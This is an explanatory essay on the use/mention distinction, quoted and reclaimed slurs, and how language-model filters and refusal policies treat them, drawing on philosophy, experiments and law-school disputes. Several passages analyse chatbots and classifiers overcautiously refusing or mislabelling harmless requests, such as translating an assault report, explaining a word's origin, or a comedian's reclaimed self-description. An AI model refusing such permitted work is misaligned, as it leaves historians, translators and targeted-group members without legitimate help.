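# Quoted and reclaimed slurs in language-model refusal policies

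## What do use, mention, slur, reclamation and refusal mean?

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests. They often also run a filter, a separate program that checks what goes into the model and what comes out. One thing that can trigger a refusal is a slur, a word that by convention demeans people as members of a group. Few people object when a chatbot declines to write insults with a slur. The disputes concern people who need the word for something else, such as historians, translators, novelists, and members of the group it insults. Critics say that a system that turns these people away treats the word as dangerous in itself. Defenders answer that there are practical reasons for caution. The argument depends on a few distinctions, most of which are older than chatbots.

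Four people might type the f-slur, an English slur for gay men, into a chatbot for different reasons. A schoolboy wants a note calling a classmate the slur. A student asks where the word comes from. A legal assistant wants a Spanish translation of a man's account of an assault, which quotes his attackers shouting the slur. A gay comedian wants a tighter version of his stage biography, which he opens by calling himself the f-slur.

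A filter that searches for a string of letters finds it in all four cases. The schoolboy's note uses the word, applying it to a person with the usual contempt. The student only mentions it, since her question is about the word itself. The assault victim also mentions it, since he is reporting what his attackers said. The comedian uses the word to describe himself, and in his biography it refers to gay men just as it does in the schoolboy's note. The difference between use and mention therefore cannot justify refusing the schoolboy and helping the comedian. The justification has to come from something else, such as who is speaking, about whom, and with what attitude.

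(Slurs appear here in full only where the exact spelling is the evidence, and otherwise under stand-ins such as "the n-word", because readers whom a slur targets should not have to meet it more often than the argument requires.)

### Use and mention

The American logician W. V. O. Quine popularized the terms "use" and "mention". In *Mathematical Logic* (1940), he wanted to keep talking with symbols separate from talking about them. Using a word means talking about whatever it stands for, while mentioning it means talking about the word itself. The standard way to mention a word in writing is to put it in quotation marks, which turns the word into a name for itself. For example, "Cicero" and "Tully" are two names for the same Roman, so whatever is true of Cicero is true of Tully. But "'Cicero' has six letters" is true and "'Tully' has six letters" is false, because these sentences are about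 the names and not the man.

In another passage Quine went further and described a whole quotation as a single word. The name inside it is then "logically no more germane" to the sentence than the verb "let" is to the word "letters". On that view, the slur in the student's question would be an accident of spelling. Most philosophers came to reject the idea, although it has found defenders since 2013. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) collects the objections. Anyone can understand a quotation of a symbol they have never seen before, which would be odd if each quotation were a new name to learn. Donald Davidson also observed that a speaker can use and mention the same words at once. In the sentence 'Quine said that quotation "has a certain anomalous feature"', the quoted words report both what Quine said and how he put it. An assault victim who writes that the barman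 refused to serve "a [slur]" is doing the same. A rule that permits mentions and forbids uses needs a clause for such cases.

Nobody has produced an exact definition of mention that all sides accept. Equating mention with quotation fails on theories that allow a speaker to mention a word without quoting it. If mentioning a word means using it to refer to itself, then every mention is a kind of use, which is at least puzzling.

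Engineers need a working definition before philosophers agree on one. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from a 2010 paper by the computer scientist Shomir Wilson, in which a word or group of words in a sentence is a mention if it refers to a property of itself. Wilson's *The Creation of a Corpus of English Metalanguage* (2012) instead defines a mention as language that someone produces to draw attention to a property of that language, which can be its spelling, pronunciation, meaning, connotation or original source. Including the source covers the assault victim, who draws attention to who said the word. The 2012 definition also depends on what the writer is trying to do rather than what the words refer to, so a filter has to infer the writer's purpose from the text.

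Wilson briefly tried to train annotators with the revised definition, but even that was too abstract for them to apply, so Wilson devised a substitution test. The annotator replaces the expression with "that word" (or "that name" or "that phrase"), takes the replacement to refer to the original expression, and checks whether the sentence still means the same thing. "Spain is the name of a European country" passes because "That name is the name of a European country" means the same thing. "Spain is a European country" fails because it becomes "That name is a European country", and a name is not a country.

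The test gives clear answers for the four requests. "Where does that word come from?" and "They shouted that word at me" keep their meaning. The schoolboy's "You are that word" and the comedian's "I am that word" do not, because, taken literally, they mean that a person is a word.

Mentions often lack quotation marks, so a search for the marks would be easy but would miss many of them. Speech has no obvious equivalent, and people say "My name is Donald" without adding "quote, unquote". In print, italics or bold type can also mark a mention. Wilson found that writers use all these cues inconsistently and for other purposes too. He built his collection from Wikipedia partly because its contributors tend to follow style conventions, and he avoided discussion boards because the cues there were erratic or absent. Even on Wikipedia, he gathered 2,393 highlighted phrases close to a word such as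 "call" or "term", and only 629 of them, about a quarter, were mentions.

Informal writers often leave out quotation marks because their readers rarely need them. If a student types "where does [slur] come from" with no punctuation, readers will understand that the question is about the word. Quotation marks are also weak evidence that a slur is only being mentioned, since a bully can put them around an insult.

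Much of the mentioning that matters online is counterspeech, which Gligorić and colleagues define as what platform users write to counteract other people's harmful speech. Counterspeech tends to repeat some of the harmful wording. In 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies, they found that the longest run of shared words averaged 3.44 words. One reply to the statement "Jews are born greedy" begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy" and traces the charge to medieval stereotypes. It repeats the whole statement without quotation marks, and only the surrounding words show that the writer disagrees.

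Counterspeech involves the writer's stance, which is separate from mention, though researchers sometimes merge the two. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built a test set in Hinglish, a mixture of English with Hindi in Roman letters. Their leading example pairs two sentences containing the same slur against women, translated as "She was called [SLUR]" and "Calling a woman [SLUR] is wrong". They treat the first as a use of the slur and label it misogynistic, and they treat the second as a harmless mention.

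By Wilson's test, though, both sentences mention the word, because "She was called that word" means the same as the original. The sentences differ in that one condemns the insult and the other only reports it, as a woman might when telling a friend what had happened to her. The example is useful for teaching a classifier to recognise condemnation, but as a definition of mention it would exclude the account of the assault victim, who may write down what his attackers shouted without adding that they were wrong to shout it.

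### Slurs, profanity and reclaimed use

Profanity, or swearing, needs no target. Someone who swears after dropping a hammer on his foot has insulted nobody. A slur is tied to a particular group, even when no member of that group is present. Theories differ on whether slurs offend because of their meaning, their history or a taboo on the word itself.

Stand-ins such as "the f-word" blur the line between slurs and profanity. Most English speakers use "the f-word" to mean a swear word, but *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of how automated systems judge reclaimed slurs, uses it to mean the anti-gay slur. A developer's decision to let a chatbot swear on request does not settle how the chatbot should handle slurs.

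Hateful speech is a separate category from slurs and swearing. "Jews are born greedy" is hateful but contains neither. In Yadav and Bhardwaj's set, 91 misogynistic sentences contain no slur and 72 do. A system that looks only for slurs will miss those 91, and it will also flag sentences that repeat a slur to condemn it.

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among or about themselves without contempt. Theories of reclamation try to explain how this happens and whether the word's meaning changes. Reclaimed use differs from quotation, and annotators answered separate questions about the two in IYKYK, the dataset Chance and Chang used. It contains 300 social media posts, a hundred for each of three slurs, and at least five annotators from the targeted communities judged each post. One question asked them to suppose that the writer belonged to the group and say whether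 the post showed "pride" reclamation, "insular" reclamation (roughly, camaraderie among insiders) or neither. Another asked about the context in which the word appeared, with answers including quotation, counterspeech, discussion of the slur, and sarcasm.

It was sensible to keep the two questions apart, because the answer to one does not settle the other. A straight fan who posts a line from the comedian's act quotes a reclaimed use but does not reclaim the slur. Anyone can quote, provided that readers can tell whose words are being quoted. Reclaimed use depends on whether the speaker belongs to the group. A post does not always reveal that, which is presumably why the annotators had to assume it. A chatbot reading the comedian's biography has the same difficulty, because it has only his word for who he is.

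For their own audit, Chance and Chang relabeled the answers about reclamation, turning pride and insular reclamation into "reclaimed" and "neither" into "derogatory". That works for a post in which someone uses the word to insult a stranger. But a student's neutral question about where the word comes from also expresses neither pride nor camaraderie, so this scheme would count it as derogatory.

### Labels and refusals

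A refusal occurs when a system declines to answer. Sometimes the model declines, with a sentence such as "I can't help with that". Sometimes a filter blocks the request before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user. The user may be unable to tell whether the model or a filter refused.

Labelling a text as hateful is different from refusing to respond to it. A classifier, a model that assigns texts to categories, does the labelling, and it outputs only a label or a number. WildGuard, a classifier from the research institute AllenAI, outputs three yes-or-no labels: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the model's response is harmful, and whether that response is a refusal. These labels can occur in any combination. Developers intend models to refuse harmful requests, and the complaint about slurs is that models also refuse harmless ones.

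Other classifiers leave more decisions to the people who use them. Google's ShieldGemma produces a probability that a text breaks a written policy, and Chance and Chang chose a cut-off of 0.5 to turn that probability into a decision. OpenAI's moderation system scores a text in several categories, including hate and harassment, and the verdict again depends on the chosen threshold. Whoever runs the service also decides how to respond to a high score, and might block the text, pass it to a human reviewer, or only log it.

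A label can therefore cause a refusal. If a classifier scores the comedian's biography as hateful and the operator's filter blocks high scores, he gets a refusal even though the model never saw his request. A model can also refuse without a classifier if it has been trained to avoid the word. On a social network, a label may get a post deleted even though nobody has asked a model for anything.

The difference between mislabeling text and refusing a request matters here because much of the research measures labels. Gligorić and colleagues, for instance, limited the GPT models in their experiments to a single token of output, either A or B. A model under that limit can put testimony in the wrong category, but it can't write out a refusal. Its errors show that it mislabels reports of abuse as abuse. Whether it would also refuse to translate such a report has to be tested separately, by asking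 it to translate one.

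## Does quoting a slur do the same harm as using it?

The legal assistant who wants a statement translated would probably say that a refusal protects nobody. The man who made the statement insults no one by repeating what his attackers shouted, and neither would a translator. Her case comes down to a short argument:

1. A slur harms people by derogating them, which means treating them as lesser because of the group they belong to.
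2. To derogate anyone with a slur, a speaker has to use it.
3. A speaker who quotes a slur does not use it.
4. So a speaker who quotes a slur does not harm anyone by derogating them.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion covers only one kind of harm, and a quoted slur may still upset someone who has had it shouted at them.

The first premise is too narrow if derogating people means insulting them to their faces. In *The Social Life of Slurs*, the linguist Nunberg (2016) points out that people mostly say slurs among themselves, out of the targeted group's hearing, often to share a sense of superiority or resentment. The third premise fails for mixed quotations, which both use and mention the word, as in the assault victim's report that the barman refused to serve "a [slur]". This exception only slightly weakens the argument, because the quotation marks still show that the barman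 chose the word.

Philosophers disagree mostly about the second premise. A man who entertains his friends by quoting his grandfather's opinions of gay men, slurs included, may spread the grandfather's contempt without asserting anything himself. Whether he has derogated anyone depends on what makes slurs derogatory.

### One sentence under rival theories

Suppose the barman said "Daniel is a [slur]", with the f-slur where the brackets are. The word could then turn up in writing in several ways:

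- Direct quotation: The barman said, "Daniel is a [slur]."
- Indirect report: The barman said that Daniel is a [slur].
- Dictionary entry: "[Slur]: a derogatory term for a gay man."
- Expurgation: The barman said, "Daniel is a f——."

Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed the simplest theory in "Slurring Words" (2013). On their view, which philosophers call prohibitionism, the f-slur means no more than "gay man", so the barman's sentence is true if Daniel is gay. The slur differs in being banned, and saying it offends anyone who cares about the ban. Putting it in quotation marks doesn't help, because the ban covers the word itself. Bolinger notes in *The Pragmatics of Slurs* that Anderson and Lepore count even a sentence stating that the n-word is a derogatory term as offensive if it contains the word. Only the expurgated version would therefore respect the ban. Direct quotation, the indirect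 report and the dictionary entry would all break it, so they would be offensive for the same reason as using the slur.

Prohibitionism explains why some people flinch at a quoted slur but accept a stand-in. It explains less well how slurs differ from other taboo words. Camp (2014), in *The Semantics of Slurs*, observes that swearing in the wrong company mainly embarrasses the speaker, whereas the target of a slur feels threatened and denigrated. Many older bigots don't treat slurs as taboo, since a slur is their ordinary word for the group.

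Nunberg thinks the theory also reverses the order of events. Only a handful of slurs are so toxic that people avoid pronouncing them, and people began avoiding them in the late twentieth century because they already found the words highly offensive. If the ban had come first, the f-slur would not have been a slur until people objected to it in the 1970s.

Lepore (2022) later changed this explanation in the lecture *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations*, tracing the offence to bad associations that particular spoken or written forms of a word trigger. That would explain why "f——" is milder than the full spelling. The philosopher Louise Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that a sound or spelling offends because people recognise it as a particular word. But recognition can't be the whole explanation, because readers also recognise the word behind the dashes.

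Christopher Hom's 2008 theory treats contempt as part of a slur's meaning. Under his definition of a slur for Chinese people, which Camp quotes, calling someone the slur means roughly that they ought to face higher college admissions standards and exclusion from management because of a list of stereotyped traits, all because of being Chinese. If the f-slur is defined similarly, the barman is asserting that Daniel deserves some set of exclusions for being gay. Nobody deserves that, so the barman's sentence is false, and the slur is true of no one.

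This theory fits the argument that mention is harmless. In the direct quotation, the writer asserts only that the barman said certain words. In the indirect report, the writer attributes a false and contemptuous belief to the barman without sharing it. Hom gives similar examples, such as a sentence stating that racists believe Chinese people are [slur]s. The dictionary entry explains what the word means. Censoring the slur would not spare Daniel any derogation, because the uncensored quotation does not derogate him.

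People often hold reporters responsible for the slurs in their reports, which is a difficulty for theories like Hom's. Hom answers that merely producing the word can cause offence. Defenders of such theories can add that a quoted word still brings its meaning to mind. For example, someone who reads "'Vomit' has five letters" will think of vomit. This plausibly explains why quoted slurs are unpleasant without appealing to a ban on the words. But it also means that a writer can bring derogatory thoughts to a reader's mind without derogating anyone.

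According to Camp, when the barman says "Daniel is a [slur]", he asserts that Daniel is gay and also commits himself to the view that a contemptuous, distancing way of thinking about gay men is appropriate. Because this commitment is not part of what he asserts, it often still belongs to the speaker when the slur is embedded in a larger sentence. In her example, someone reports that John thinks [slur]s can't be trusted to handle cash. Most people who hear this will take the reporter, as well as John, to think of the group in that contemptuous way.

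On Camp's account, the indirect report about Daniel is risky for the person who makes it. Direct quotation ought to commit only the barman, and a dictionary entry ought to commit its compiler to nothing. Expurgating the quotation removes no commitment. Yet Camp accepts that hearers typically take offence even at direct quotations. The philosophers Beaver and Stanley, in work drawn from their book *The Politics of Language*, call slurs "hyper-projective" for this reason. Quotation usually blocks background meanings, such as the assumption in "he has stopped smoking" that he used to smoke, but slurs keep some of their effects when quoted.

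Bolinger's answer is based on manners. Competent speakers know that "gay" is available, that the slur is less acceptable, and that people associate the slur with contempt. A speaker who chooses it anyway signals that he endorses that contempt. The indirect report about Daniel sends this signal because its writer was paraphrasing and could have picked another word. A direct quotation usually doesn't. If a police officer insists on hearing exactly what the barman said, the witness has no other word to choose, and listeners will direct any indignation at the barman.

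Bolinger applies the same reasoning to dictionaries, using a real case. In 1998 a Merriam-Webster dictionary gave "a Black person" as the first definition of the n-word, with a note that people usually took it to be offensive. Delphine Abraham complained that the definition applied the slur to her and anyone else with dark skin. She wanted a definition that identified the word as derogatory, and did not ask for the entry to be removed. Bolinger argues that an entry with such a definition can contain the slur without endorsing it.

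Expurgation complicates this theory because the person quoting has a choice again once a stand-in exists. Bolinger notes that people who quote the n-word in high-profile cases are criticised for not saying "the n-word" instead. So quoting a slur that has a familiar stand-in may cause offence even where quoting an equally contemptuous slur that has none would not. But choosing the full word over "the n-word" does not show that the speaker prefers it to "Black". The speaker may only care about accuracy, or may not care much about who is listening.

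Nunberg agrees with Anderson and Lepore that a slur means no more than its neutral counterpart, and with Bolinger that the choice of word matters. He thinks it matters because it aligns the speaker with the group that uses the word: "slurs are derogative because they're the words that racists use". On his account, someone who calls Daniel a [slur] speaks as a member of a group that despises gay men. The word draws its force from that group, so it can hurt even when the speaker is unknown and has no influence.

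A direct quotation shows that the barman was speaking that way. The indirect report has no quotation marks, so a listener may suspect that the word is the reporter's own. Lexicographers can describe how bigots talk without talking that way themselves. On this view, though, the 1998 definition was misleading because it presented a word belonging to racists as if it belonged to English speakers in general. The stand-in "f——" helps because it shows that the writer dissociates himself from people who say the word freely.

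Nunberg also observes that mentioning a slur is often unsettling but far less offensive than applying it to someone, and that people object more to hearing it than to reading it. In 2013 American broadcast and cable news networks aired the n-word only three times, each time spoken by a Black person recalling childhood insults. Newspapers printed it more freely. A television reporter in Bloomsburg, Pennsylvania, looked for residents who thought the local paper had "crossed the line" by printing the word in a story about a school board member who had said it, but he found none.

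### How offensive do people find reported slurs?

Philosophers usually answer these questions from their own reactions to invented sentences. Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi (2019), in *How bad is it to report a slur?*, tested other people's reactions. They compared slurs with insults that target no group, presenting each alone, in sentences of the form "X is a P", and in indirect reports of the form "Y said that X is a P".

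Cepollaro and colleagues found that slurs on their own came across as more offensive than insults. Placing the words in a sentence about someone made the insults more offensive and the slurs less so. One likely reason is that an insult such as "idiot" has no victim until somebody applies it, whereas a slur has a target group from the start. Both kinds of word were less offensive in an indirect report, but still offensive.

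The three researchers take the drop as evidence against prohibitionism. Both "X is a P" and the report of it contain the banned word, so if breaking the ban caused the offence, both should offend equally. A prohibitionist could answer that people enforce the ban less strictly against reporters. That is possible, but the obvious reason for such leniency is that the contempt is someone else's, and prohibitionism was supposed to explain the offence without appealing to contempt.

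*Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment by members of the same team, gave people Italian slurs and insults in four kinds of sentence: a plain statement, a direct quotation, an indirect report, and a mixed quotation in which only the offensive words had quotation marks. All three kinds of report were less offensive than the plain statement, but still offensive to some degree. The indirect report was more offensive than the direct quotation for slurs, but not for insults.

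Hom's theory doesn't explain why one kind of report should be worse, since it clears both. The results fit Camp, Bolinger and Nunberg better, since all three hold a reporter who paraphrases a slur more responsible for it than one who quotes it. The results for insults are a problem for Bolinger in particular. She argues that slurs and rude words follow the same pattern, so that "Bob said he was done with all this shit" reflects on the speaker as well as on Bob. If so, insults should also be worse in indirect reports than in quotations. She does say that the pattern is usually weaker for rude words, and an experiment might miss a small difference. The researchers suggest that because slurs are hate speech, speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from the words.

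The experiments are limited as evidence about harm because they measure how offensive people find a sentence. Bolinger distinguishes this from whether the speaker has done something that warrants offence, and from whether a hearer with limited information can reasonably take offence. A target of a slur might reasonably take offence at a quotation whose purpose he can't see, even though the speaker meant well. The 2024 experiment also did not compare quoted slurs with expurgated ones, the comparison a teacher or editor usually needs.

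### The dispute over quoting slurs in class

American law teachers have argued for years about whether quoting a slur does the same harm as using it, because legal cases often depend on what somebody said. The best-known defence of quoting is Kennedy and Volokh's *The New Taboo* (2020), which a law review published in 2021. Randall Kennedy is a Harvard law professor who has written a history of the n-word. Eugene Volokh, a law professor then at UCLA, studies free speech and has since complained about chatbots that refuse to discuss offensive words.

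In a draft of the article, Kennedy and Volokh list incidents in which professors caused controversy by quoting slurs. One professor quoted the defendants in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a leading Supreme Court case on free speech that arose from a Ku Klux Klan rally. Another quoted the facts of a lawsuit over emotional distress and wrongful dismissal, and a third quoted a remark attributed to Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary. The list also includes Volokh himself, who quoted the facts of a hate speech prosecution.

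Their main argument starts from legal practice. Law schools train lawyers, and lawyers and judges routinely quote slurs when the facts of a case include them, according to *The New Taboo*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law blog that Volokh founded. The n-word appears in more than 10,000 court cases, according to another post there, *Wake Forest Dean Apologizes for Constitutional Law Professor's Quoting the Word*. Why Evolution Is True's *When, if ever, can you use the “n-word”?* (2020), which summarizes the two professors' case, lists Thurgood Marshall, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas among the judges who have written it out. On this view, the line between using a slur and mentioning it is clear enough to guide professors, who may quote slurs but should not insult anyone with them. Kennedy (2021) concluded in *The Case for Quoting the N-word in University Classrooms* that a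 word found in key court decisions should not be taboo in law schools.

Legal practice is good evidence that competent, well-meaning people quote slurs without derogating anyone. Few readers would accuse Marshall, who spent much of his career fighting segregation, of endorsing the n-word. But legal practice doesn't show that a teacher should say the word aloud. Readers choose when to open a judge's opinion, and the opinion has to record the facts. A teacher can assign the opinion with the word intact and say "the n-word" in class. Since people object to hearing slurs more than to reading them, that compromise may avoid much of the distress with little loss.

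The legal news site Above the Law (2021) published a columnist's attack on *The New Taboo*. Kennedy and Volokh pointed out that less than two years earlier the site had itself printed the n-word in full, in a quoted passage about the history of drug prohibition. Above the Law then published a response from the editor who had been in charge when the passage appeared. The site had been inconsistent, but that doesn't show that the columnist was wrong about classrooms.

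Critics of quoting slurs usually argue first that it causes distress. At Rutgers Law School, a student quoted the n-word from a court decision in a meeting with a professor, Vera Bergelson, and a recording of the meeting later circulated. Upset Black students raised it with another professor, who alerted a dean, according to a news report quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy. A petition called for apologies from the student and from Bergelson, who said that she had not heard the word and would have corrected the student if she had. The dean, David Lopez, supported a policy against saying the word in class because it "can be triggering, even in the context of a case", as Simple Justice's *The Worst Word And The Damage Done* (2021) reports. Some of his colleagues objected that such a policy threatened academic freedom.

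Lopez's reason holds even if the argument that mention is harmless is sound, because the student's classmates could find the word painful without her having derogated anyone. Kennedy would not yield to that reason. In a letter to colleagues after a similar dispute at Stanford, he promised no deference to "demands for silence" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Prof. Randall Kennedy (Harvard Law) on Accurately Quoting Racial Epithets*). He may be right that distress should not settle what a university teaches, but a teacher who can make the same point without causing distress still has a reason to do so.

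Listeners can also respond without any ban. The Popehat Report describes a speaker who said the n-word several times to a class in connection with Kennedy's book. Some students walked out, he carried on with the rest, and the school later apologised for his choice of words. The blog argues that the students were exercising free expression too. The response went further at Columbia University, where someone filed a complaint against Dinah PoKempner, an adjunct professor, for telling her class about a conversation with a Klan member that included racist epithets. The Volokh Conspiracy reprints a passage in which the National Coalition Against Censorship and other groups said they were deeply concerned by efforts to punish her.

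The critics' strongest practical argument is that expurgation, or replacing the slur with a stand-in, seems to preserve the lesson without causing the pain. Kennedy and Volokh answer that expurgation is inaccurate and distorts the offence. How much it distorts depends on the word and the lesson. In a transcript that Volokh quotes, a speaker asks whether he has to "be a [n-word] to be served in this place". Any American law student will know which word was replaced and still understand the complaint. The force of the actual word matters more if the class is discussing whether a phrase was likely to provoke a fight. Stand-ins also work badly for slurs that few people know. Readers can't decode "the k-word" unless they already know the slur, and "the f-word" is ambiguous.

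Finally, some people quote slurs as an excuse to say them. A boy can torment a gay classmate by reading him the dictionary entry for the f-slur every morning. Each reading is a mention, but it plainly derogates the classmate, so such cases refute the idea that mention is always harmless, and with it premise 2 as stated. They don't show that the word alone derogates him, because he would have understood the insult perfectly well if the boy had read out an entry for "gay" in the same tone. People who quote slurs for good reasons still face a problem, because listeners can't always tell a teacher's purpose from a provocateur's. Even Stojnić and Lepore (2025), who have academic reasons to discuss such words, call saying them for teaching or art "inherently risky" in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*.

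### When the reader has asked for the word

Most of these disputes concern people who had not asked to hear a slur. The students at Rutgers came to learn law, and everyone in a room hears a slur said aloud. By contrast, a student who types "where does [slur] come from" into a chatbot has chosen the subject and already spelled the word, and the reply appears on her own screen.

Distress gives little reason to refuse her, because a reply that repeats the word shows her nothing she hasn't just written. The concern is stronger when a user asks for a document rather than a word. Someone who requests a summary of a trial transcript may not expect slurs in it, and a teacher may project the summary in front of a class. A stand-in for the slur or a short warning seems reasonable in those cases, and neither requires a refusal.

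The case for expurgation also weakens, but it doesn't disappear. A reply can explain the word's origin to the student while writing "the slur" throughout, but if she has read "the k-word" in a novel and asks what it stands for, a reply that uses only the stand-in doesn't answer her question. The legal assistant's translation has a similar problem, because a Spanish reader can't work out an English slur, or how severe it was, from an initial and some dashes. Bolinger's example of the hearer who insists on the speaker's exact words fits both women. On Bolinger's theory, a person who supplies the word under those conditions signals no preference for it, because no substitute would answer the question.

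The worry about pretexts carries over best, but it now concerns the person asking. The schoolboy might ask for his note as a line of dialogue, with an insult to a named classmate in quotation marks. The quotation marks would not make it a report, because nobody had said the line before he asked for it. Refusing is easy to defend here, because the boy would be getting a new insult to send. If he asks only for the slur's definition, refusing would do little to protect his classmate, because he already knows the word and could look it up in a dictionary.

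## What changes when a group reclaims a slur, and can a model take part?

The arguments for tolerating quotation don't apply to the comedian, because he isn't quoting anyone when he calls himself the f-slur. Most people would still say that he insults no one, at least partly because he is gay. Philosophers disagree about why his being gay makes a difference. Their disagreement matters for chatbots, which belong to no group that a slur targets and usually can't check whether the user does.

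### "Queer" and the n-word

By the 1980s "queer" was the most common and most harmful slur for gay and trans people, according to a history of the word by the linguist Robin Brontsema, which *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) summarizes. Homophobia during the AIDS crisis and a rise in anti-gay crime led activists to found groups such as Queer Nation. At New York's 1990 Pride parade they handed out a flyer that called the word "a sly and ironic weapon we can steal from the homophobe's hands" and told its readers that straight people were their enemy. The activists did not mean "queer" as a polite synonym for "gay", but other people began using it that way. Television producers put it in the titles of shows about gay men, universities opened Queer Studies departments, and most people now use it as an umbrella term for anyone who is transgender or not heterosexual.

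The n-word has not spread in this way. Jacquelyn Rahman, another linguist Jusińska draws on, traces Black speakers' own uses of it back to enslaved communities. Public uses came much later. Dick Gregory made it the title of his 1964 autobiography, and Richard Pryor brought it into stand-up comedy. Black friends may say it with affection or respect, but white Americans still can't, and Popa-Wyatt observes in *Reclamation* that it has never been a workable label for activist groups. Many Black speakers end the word with a vowel instead of a hard "r", which Rahman attributes to the sound system of African American English. Linguists haven't settled whether that makes it a new word. Even if it does, the distinction wouldn't help a filter much, because anyone can type the vowel spelling.

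In *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020), the philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In what she calls pride reclamation, members of a group use the word while expressing pride in belonging, and publicly present it as a fitting name for the group. In insular reclamation, they use it mainly to express camaraderie in the face of oppression and don't offer it to outsiders. People who march under the name "queer" have tacitly authorized everyone else to use it, but Black friends who greet each other with the n-word have not, because the greeting draws on an experience of discrimination that outsiders don't share.

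The comedian's word doesn't fit neatly into either category. He says it in public and with evident pride, but few straight people would conclude that they may now say it too. Acceptance also rises and falls over time. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, describe how American entertainment made casual use of the f-slur seem normal in the early 2000s, until advocacy in the mid-2010s made people reconsider. The b-word now appears in the names of restaurants and a lip balm. A developer who listed reclaimed slurs would therefore soon have to update the list.

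### What gives a speaker the right to the word?

Jeshion argues that a reclaimed slur acquires a new meaning. At first, the word conventionally expresses contempt. Some speakers break that convention, others imitate them, and eventually a new convention replaces the old one or exists alongside it. Speakers who reclaim a word with pride break the convention sincerely, through tone of voice, gesture and open statements. Insular reclamation begins with irony, as when friends trade mock insults, and the ironic use becomes a conventional way of showing camaraderie.

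Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore, the prohibitionists who hold that slurs are simply banned words, objected to theories that give a reclaimed slur two meanings. Anyone can use "bank" to mean a lender or the side of a river, so these theories need to explain why an outsider can't use a reclaimed slur in its friendly sense.

Ritchie (2017), in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, replies that the friendly meaning includes a "we", and that what speakers can mean by "we" depends on the groups they belong to. A woman who says "We are less likely to contract the disease than men are" can mean that women are less likely to contract it, but a man can't mean that by the same sentence. Likewise, the comedian's self-description conveys something like "I'm one of us", and a straight man who says the same word has no such "us" to refer to. Ritchie applies this only to words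 that keep both meanings. She excludes "queer" because she thinks anyone can now use it in its newer sense.

Claudia Bianchi, a philosopher of language, argued in 2014 that reclamation can begin before the slur gains a new meaning. On her account, a speaker who reclaims a slur echoes the people who use it as an insult and shows that he rejects their attitude, much as someone caught in a downpour might repeat the forecaster's promise of sunshine. In her example, two gay friends, Al and Bob, are discussing a new colleague, Tom, and Al says he is sure that Tom is a [slur]. Al is asserting that Tom is gay, but he is also echoing the idea that gay men deserve contempt to mock it.

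The joke works only if Bob can tell that Al is joking. That Al is gay is strong evidence, though other evidence is possible. A straight colleague might reject homophobia just as firmly, but he would struggle to make that clear to everyone within earshot. Claudia Bianchi allows that selected outsiders can manage it under tightly controlled conditions. On her account, then, being gay helps a speaker make himself understood, whereas on Ritchie's it is part of what makes the friendly meaning available at all.

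The echo account fits Al better than it fits a crowd chanting "We're here, we're queer, get used to it". Jeshion holds that pride reclamation need not involve mockery, and a university that lists a course in Queer Studies is not mocking anyone. Claudia Bianchi accepts that "queer" has changed its meaning and is no longer an echo. Jusińska therefore combines the two theories, proposing that echoes start the process and repetition turns them into a new meaning. This seems the most plausible account of "queer", which the activists of 1990 called an ironic weapon and people now use without irony.

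Anderson later offered his own account in a 2018 chapter, which Popa-Wyatt summarizes. He ties each use of a slur to a community of practice, the sociolinguistic term for people who share ways of talking because they regularly do things together. Within such a community, a speaker can use the n-word to "address" someone, presenting him as worthy of recognition, whereas "calling" someone the word presents him as contemptible. This distinction helps explain why a group member's use of a slur isn't always friendly. Less conspicuous gay men, for example, have sometimes used slurs against flamboyant ones.

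A speaker may not have to belong to the group to reclaim a slur. *Who Reclaims Slurs?* (Ritchie, 2022) argues that outsiders sometimes succeed under special circumstances. Ritchie mentions fans of the Brazilian football club Flamengo, who adopted a slur for slum residents after rival fans used it against them. She treats the case as close to in-group reclamation because the fans had already become targets of the slur.

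### Does self-labelling weaken a slur?

People who reclaim a slur say that using it themselves takes power away from bigots. The psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues tested this in ten experiments, published in 2013 as *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, volunteers named a slur for a group they belonged to. Half then recalled a time when the group had power, and the other half recalled a time when it was powerless. Those who recalled the group having power were more willing to apply the slur to themselves. A similar experiment found that the group's power made the difference, not the individual's.

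In other experiments, people felt more powerful after labelling themselves with a derogatory word such as "queer", observers thought them and their group more powerful, and the label itself seemed less negative. The effects did not appear with "woman" or "straight". The samples were small, with two of the experiments averaging about 73 participants each. The effects were around half to two-thirds of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider medium-sized.

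*From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets* (Mauro Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the main results with gay men and added a comparison that the original work lacked. Participants recalled an occasion when they had used a homophobic label for themselves, when another gay man had used one for them, or when a heterosexual man had. In the first study, 158 men each recalled one kind of occasion. In the second, 99 men recalled all three. Everyone rated how negative the label felt and how powerful he had felt, on scales from 1 to 7.

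| Who used the label | Negativity (study 1) | Negativity (study 2) | Own power (study 1) | Own power (study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 4.33 | 3.58 | 5.19 | 5.55 |
| Another gay man | 3.93 | 4.04 | 4.24 | 4.25 |
| A heterosexual man | 6.25 | 6.30 | 2.92 | 2.46 |

Gay men rated labels from other gay men about as negatively as labels they applied to themselves, and much less negatively than labels from heterosexual men. Labels from other gay men still scored around the middle of the scale, so reclaiming these words had not made them pleasant.

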